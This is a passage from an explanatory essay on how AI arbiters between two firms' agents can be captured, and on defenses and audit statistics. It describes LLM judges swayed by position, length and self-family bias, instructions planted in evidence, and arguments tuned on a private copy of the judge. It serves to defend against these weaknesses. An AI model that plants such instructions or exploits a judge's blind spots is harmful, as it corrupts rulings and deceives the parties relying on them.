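Whoever operates an arbiter can profit from it without changing any rulings. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) cite blockchains as a warning. Certain blockchain participants decide the order in which trades go through. They can see a large purchase coming, buy first, and sell after the purchase raises the price. Similarly, if a company running the arbiter for Alder and Birch learned from the evidence that Birch was about to open a depot, it could buy the land next door.

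Sun and colleagues also describe an operator who takes bribes to misreport what an agent's program contains. The operator runs little risk because no single agent has evidence of the deception. The value of d in the bribe calculation would therefore be close to zero, and no realistic fee would keep the operator honest.

Sun and colleagues distinguish two defenses. The operator can attach a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed model, or the parties can monitor the operator and penalize it for cheating. In 2023, such proofs slowed a model the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by a factor of 10 to 20. Monitoring adds less overhead, but it fails when a single act of cheating can earn more than any possible penalty. Sun and colleagues mention blockchain incidents that caused losses of $20 million. Secure hardware, which the firms might already use to protect their evidence, has an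 overhead between those of proofs and monitoring.

### Arguments built for one judge

Proof that the right model made the ruling does not prevent one side from exploiting that model's weaknesses. Language models acting as judges can favor the submission they read first, the longer one, or one written by a model from their own family. They may also follow instructions planted in the evidence. These effects differ between models and can change with a new version, so the firms should measure them on the exact model they plan to use.

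To check whether the model favors whichever side comes first, the firms can submit 200 staged cases twice, reversing the order of the submissions the second time. Suppose the ruling changes in 30 cases, and in 24 of those the model both times sided with the firm that came first. Without a preference for either position, the expected number would be about 15, so the model clearly favors the first. The firms could then run every real case in both orders and send it to a human if the rulings differ.

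They can test the other biases by changing one feature at a time. They can pad a submission without adding facts, have models from different families rewrite the same argument, or include harmless planted instructions in some of the staged evidence. If padded arguments win more often, a word limit is an easy remedy. If the arbiter favors arguments written by its own model family, a neutral program can restate both sides' arguments in the same style before the arbiter reads them.

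Planted instructions are more dangerous, since one that works could decide the case. The firms could reuse the fixed form that a separate program fills in from the logs, so that the arbiter doesn't see most of the parties' own text. But planted text could also manipulate that program, and a fixed form can't record facts that nobody expected. A person should therefore read the original documents whenever a large fine is possible, and the mandate should treat planting an instruction as a serious breach in itself.

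If Alder has a copy of the arbiter's model, Alder's agent can also test arguments on it in private until one works. If each new version of a bad argument has a 1% chance of persuading the model, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. The recorded verdicts in Ciliberto and colleagues' contracts stop an agent from asking the official expert again, but not from practicing on a copy.

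The firms could agree on five models from different developers and draw one by lot after both sides have submitted their arguments. If an argument that Alder tuned to one model is certain to persuade that model but has only a 20% chance of persuading each of the others, its overall chance falls to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%. The protection is weaker if the models share blind spots. The draw also makes rulings less predictable, and predictability was one of the main reasons to choose a fixed model.

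### Capturing an advisor nobody consults

When the agents only model the regulator, there is nobody to bribe, but somebody can still influence the agents by changing what they believe she would say. Alder could sponsor articles that describe her as a champion of hard competition, or collect her most lenient decisions in a convenient database that both agents use. If both agents rely on the same language model to predict what she would say, the company that trains it can accidentally change those predictions in its next update.

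The real regulator is also a target for capture. If her future statements count as evidence of what she would advise, Alder could pay her to lecture on the benefits of using customer data. Agents that follow the central figure of a religion face an older form of this problem, because whoever controls the accepted interpretation of the texts influences every ruling the agents model.

The firms can guard against this by fixing the evidence at signing, for example by allowing only decisions that the regulator published before that date. Nobody can then add to the record, but the model of the regulator will never reflect new information. A firm with better researchers might still have proposed her because her old decisions favor it.

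This kind of capture is hard to notice, since both agents may shift together and never disagree. The firms can send a few of the month's modeled cases to the real regulator, or to a person who knows her work well, and compare the answers. If the modeled rulings consistently favor Alder more than the real answers do, the firms should go back to an earlier version of the model. Checking ten cases a month would cost much less than having her hear every dispute.

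### What each defense costs

| Route to capture | Defense | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bribes | A deposit from the arbiter, or a panel | Lost interest, or two more fees |
| Hope of repeat business | A fixed retainer, and assignment by lot from a pool | Pay for quiet months, and arbiters who know the network less well |
| Control of appointment | Shared test results and past rulings | Each firm gives up an advantage |
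| Ownership of the model or hardware | A neutral operator who must prove which model ran | Slower rulings and fewer candidates |
| Tailored arguments | Fixed forms, word limits and a model drawn by lot | Lost detail and less predictable rulings |
| Influence over a modeled advisor | Evidence fixed at signing, with occasional checks | An advisor who doesn't learn, and her fee |

Rotation can undermine the defense against bribes. If the firms appoint a new arbiter every year and never rehire anyone, no arbiter depends on Alder's goodwill, but none has future fees to lose by taking a bribe. The firms could instead join nine other ventures in sharing a pool of ten arbiters, with a lottery to assign each case. Each arbiter would hear about as many cases as before, and no single firm could promise more work. Alder also wouldn't know whom to bribe until the lottery was held.

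Blind submissions, which hide the parties' names, suit a large provider with many similar cases. They help Alder and Birch less, because an arbiter who knows the network can tell whose agent arranged the schedule. Published reasons help outsiders notice when an arbiter treats similar cases differently. If the full reasons are too sensitive to publish, the firms could give them to an auditor.

If these defenses fail, each firm needs to be able to leave. Suppose a captured arbiter never fines Alder but still deters Birch. In the earlier model, Birch's expected payoff for the year falls from 10 to 4. It would get 7 alone, so it loses 0.25 for each month it stays. If Birch notices after four months and can leave immediately, it has lost about 1. A six-month notice period would raise the loss to about 2.5.

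If the firms have a right to dismiss the arbiter, Alder could capture the arbiter by threatening dismissal before every important ruling. A dismissal should therefore apply only to future cases, and the dismissed arbiter should keep the retainer for the rest of the term. Each firm could dismiss an arbiter once a year without giving a reason. The substitute named in the contract would serve until the firms agree on a replacement.

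### How many rulings an audit needs

The simplest audit is to count how often each firm wins. If the cases are evenly balanced, a neutral arbiter should rule for Alder about half the time. A lead over a few rulings can easily be luck, since a neutral arbiter would rule for Alder in six or more of ten cases about 38% of the time.

Suppose the firms want a test that wrongly accuses a neutral arbiter only 5% of the time and catches a biased one 80% of the time. The number of rulings required is roughly

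n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

where p is Alder's true win rate under the biased arbiter. For a rate of 60%, the top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39 and the bottom is 0.1, so n is about 194.

| Alder's true win rate | Rulings needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | About 780 |
| 60% | About 194 |
| 70% | About 47 |
| 80% | About 20 |

An arbiter who hears five cases a year would need 39 years to produce 194 rulings. Alder and Birch can therefore catch only obvious bias from their own record, so they should ask providers to publish results across all their clients. A provider with 1,000 rulings a year could detect a 60% win rate for some type of client in a few months.

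The cases are rarely balanced, though. If Alder settles whenever it is clearly wrong and fights only when it has a good defense, it should win more than half. The same is true if Birch brings many weak complaints. The firms avoid this problem by auditing with staged cases, in which they know who ought to win.

The firms need fewer rulings if they submit each staged case twice, with their roles exchanged. Suppose the arbiter is otherwise consistent but lets Alder win one in five of the cases it should lose. Alder would then win 60% of a balanced set, and it would win in both roles in about a fifth of the pairs, which should never happen. With 40 pairs, the firms would expect eight such double wins. Even six for Alder and none for Birch would be convincing evidence of bias, because if the arbiter's errors favored neither firm, six double wins would all go to the same firm only about 3% of the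 time. This test suits an AI arbiter, which can judge the 80 cases in an afternoon, better than a human, who would notice that the cases come in pairs.

The auditor should also compare the sizes of the fines, because an arbiter could rule against both firms equally often but fine Alder only 2 for conduct that costs Birch 6.

Firms can't detect a single bribe from win rates, because an arbiter who decides 19 small cases fairly and takes a bribe in the twentieth will still have an excellent record. For the largest cases, the firms could pay a second arbiter to judge the same file without seeing the first ruling. A disagreement wouldn't by itself prove bribery, since two honest arbiters who each catch 80% of defectors and make unrelated mistakes will disagree about 32% of the guilty. But the firms could use disagreements to decide which files to reopen and whose bank records to request.
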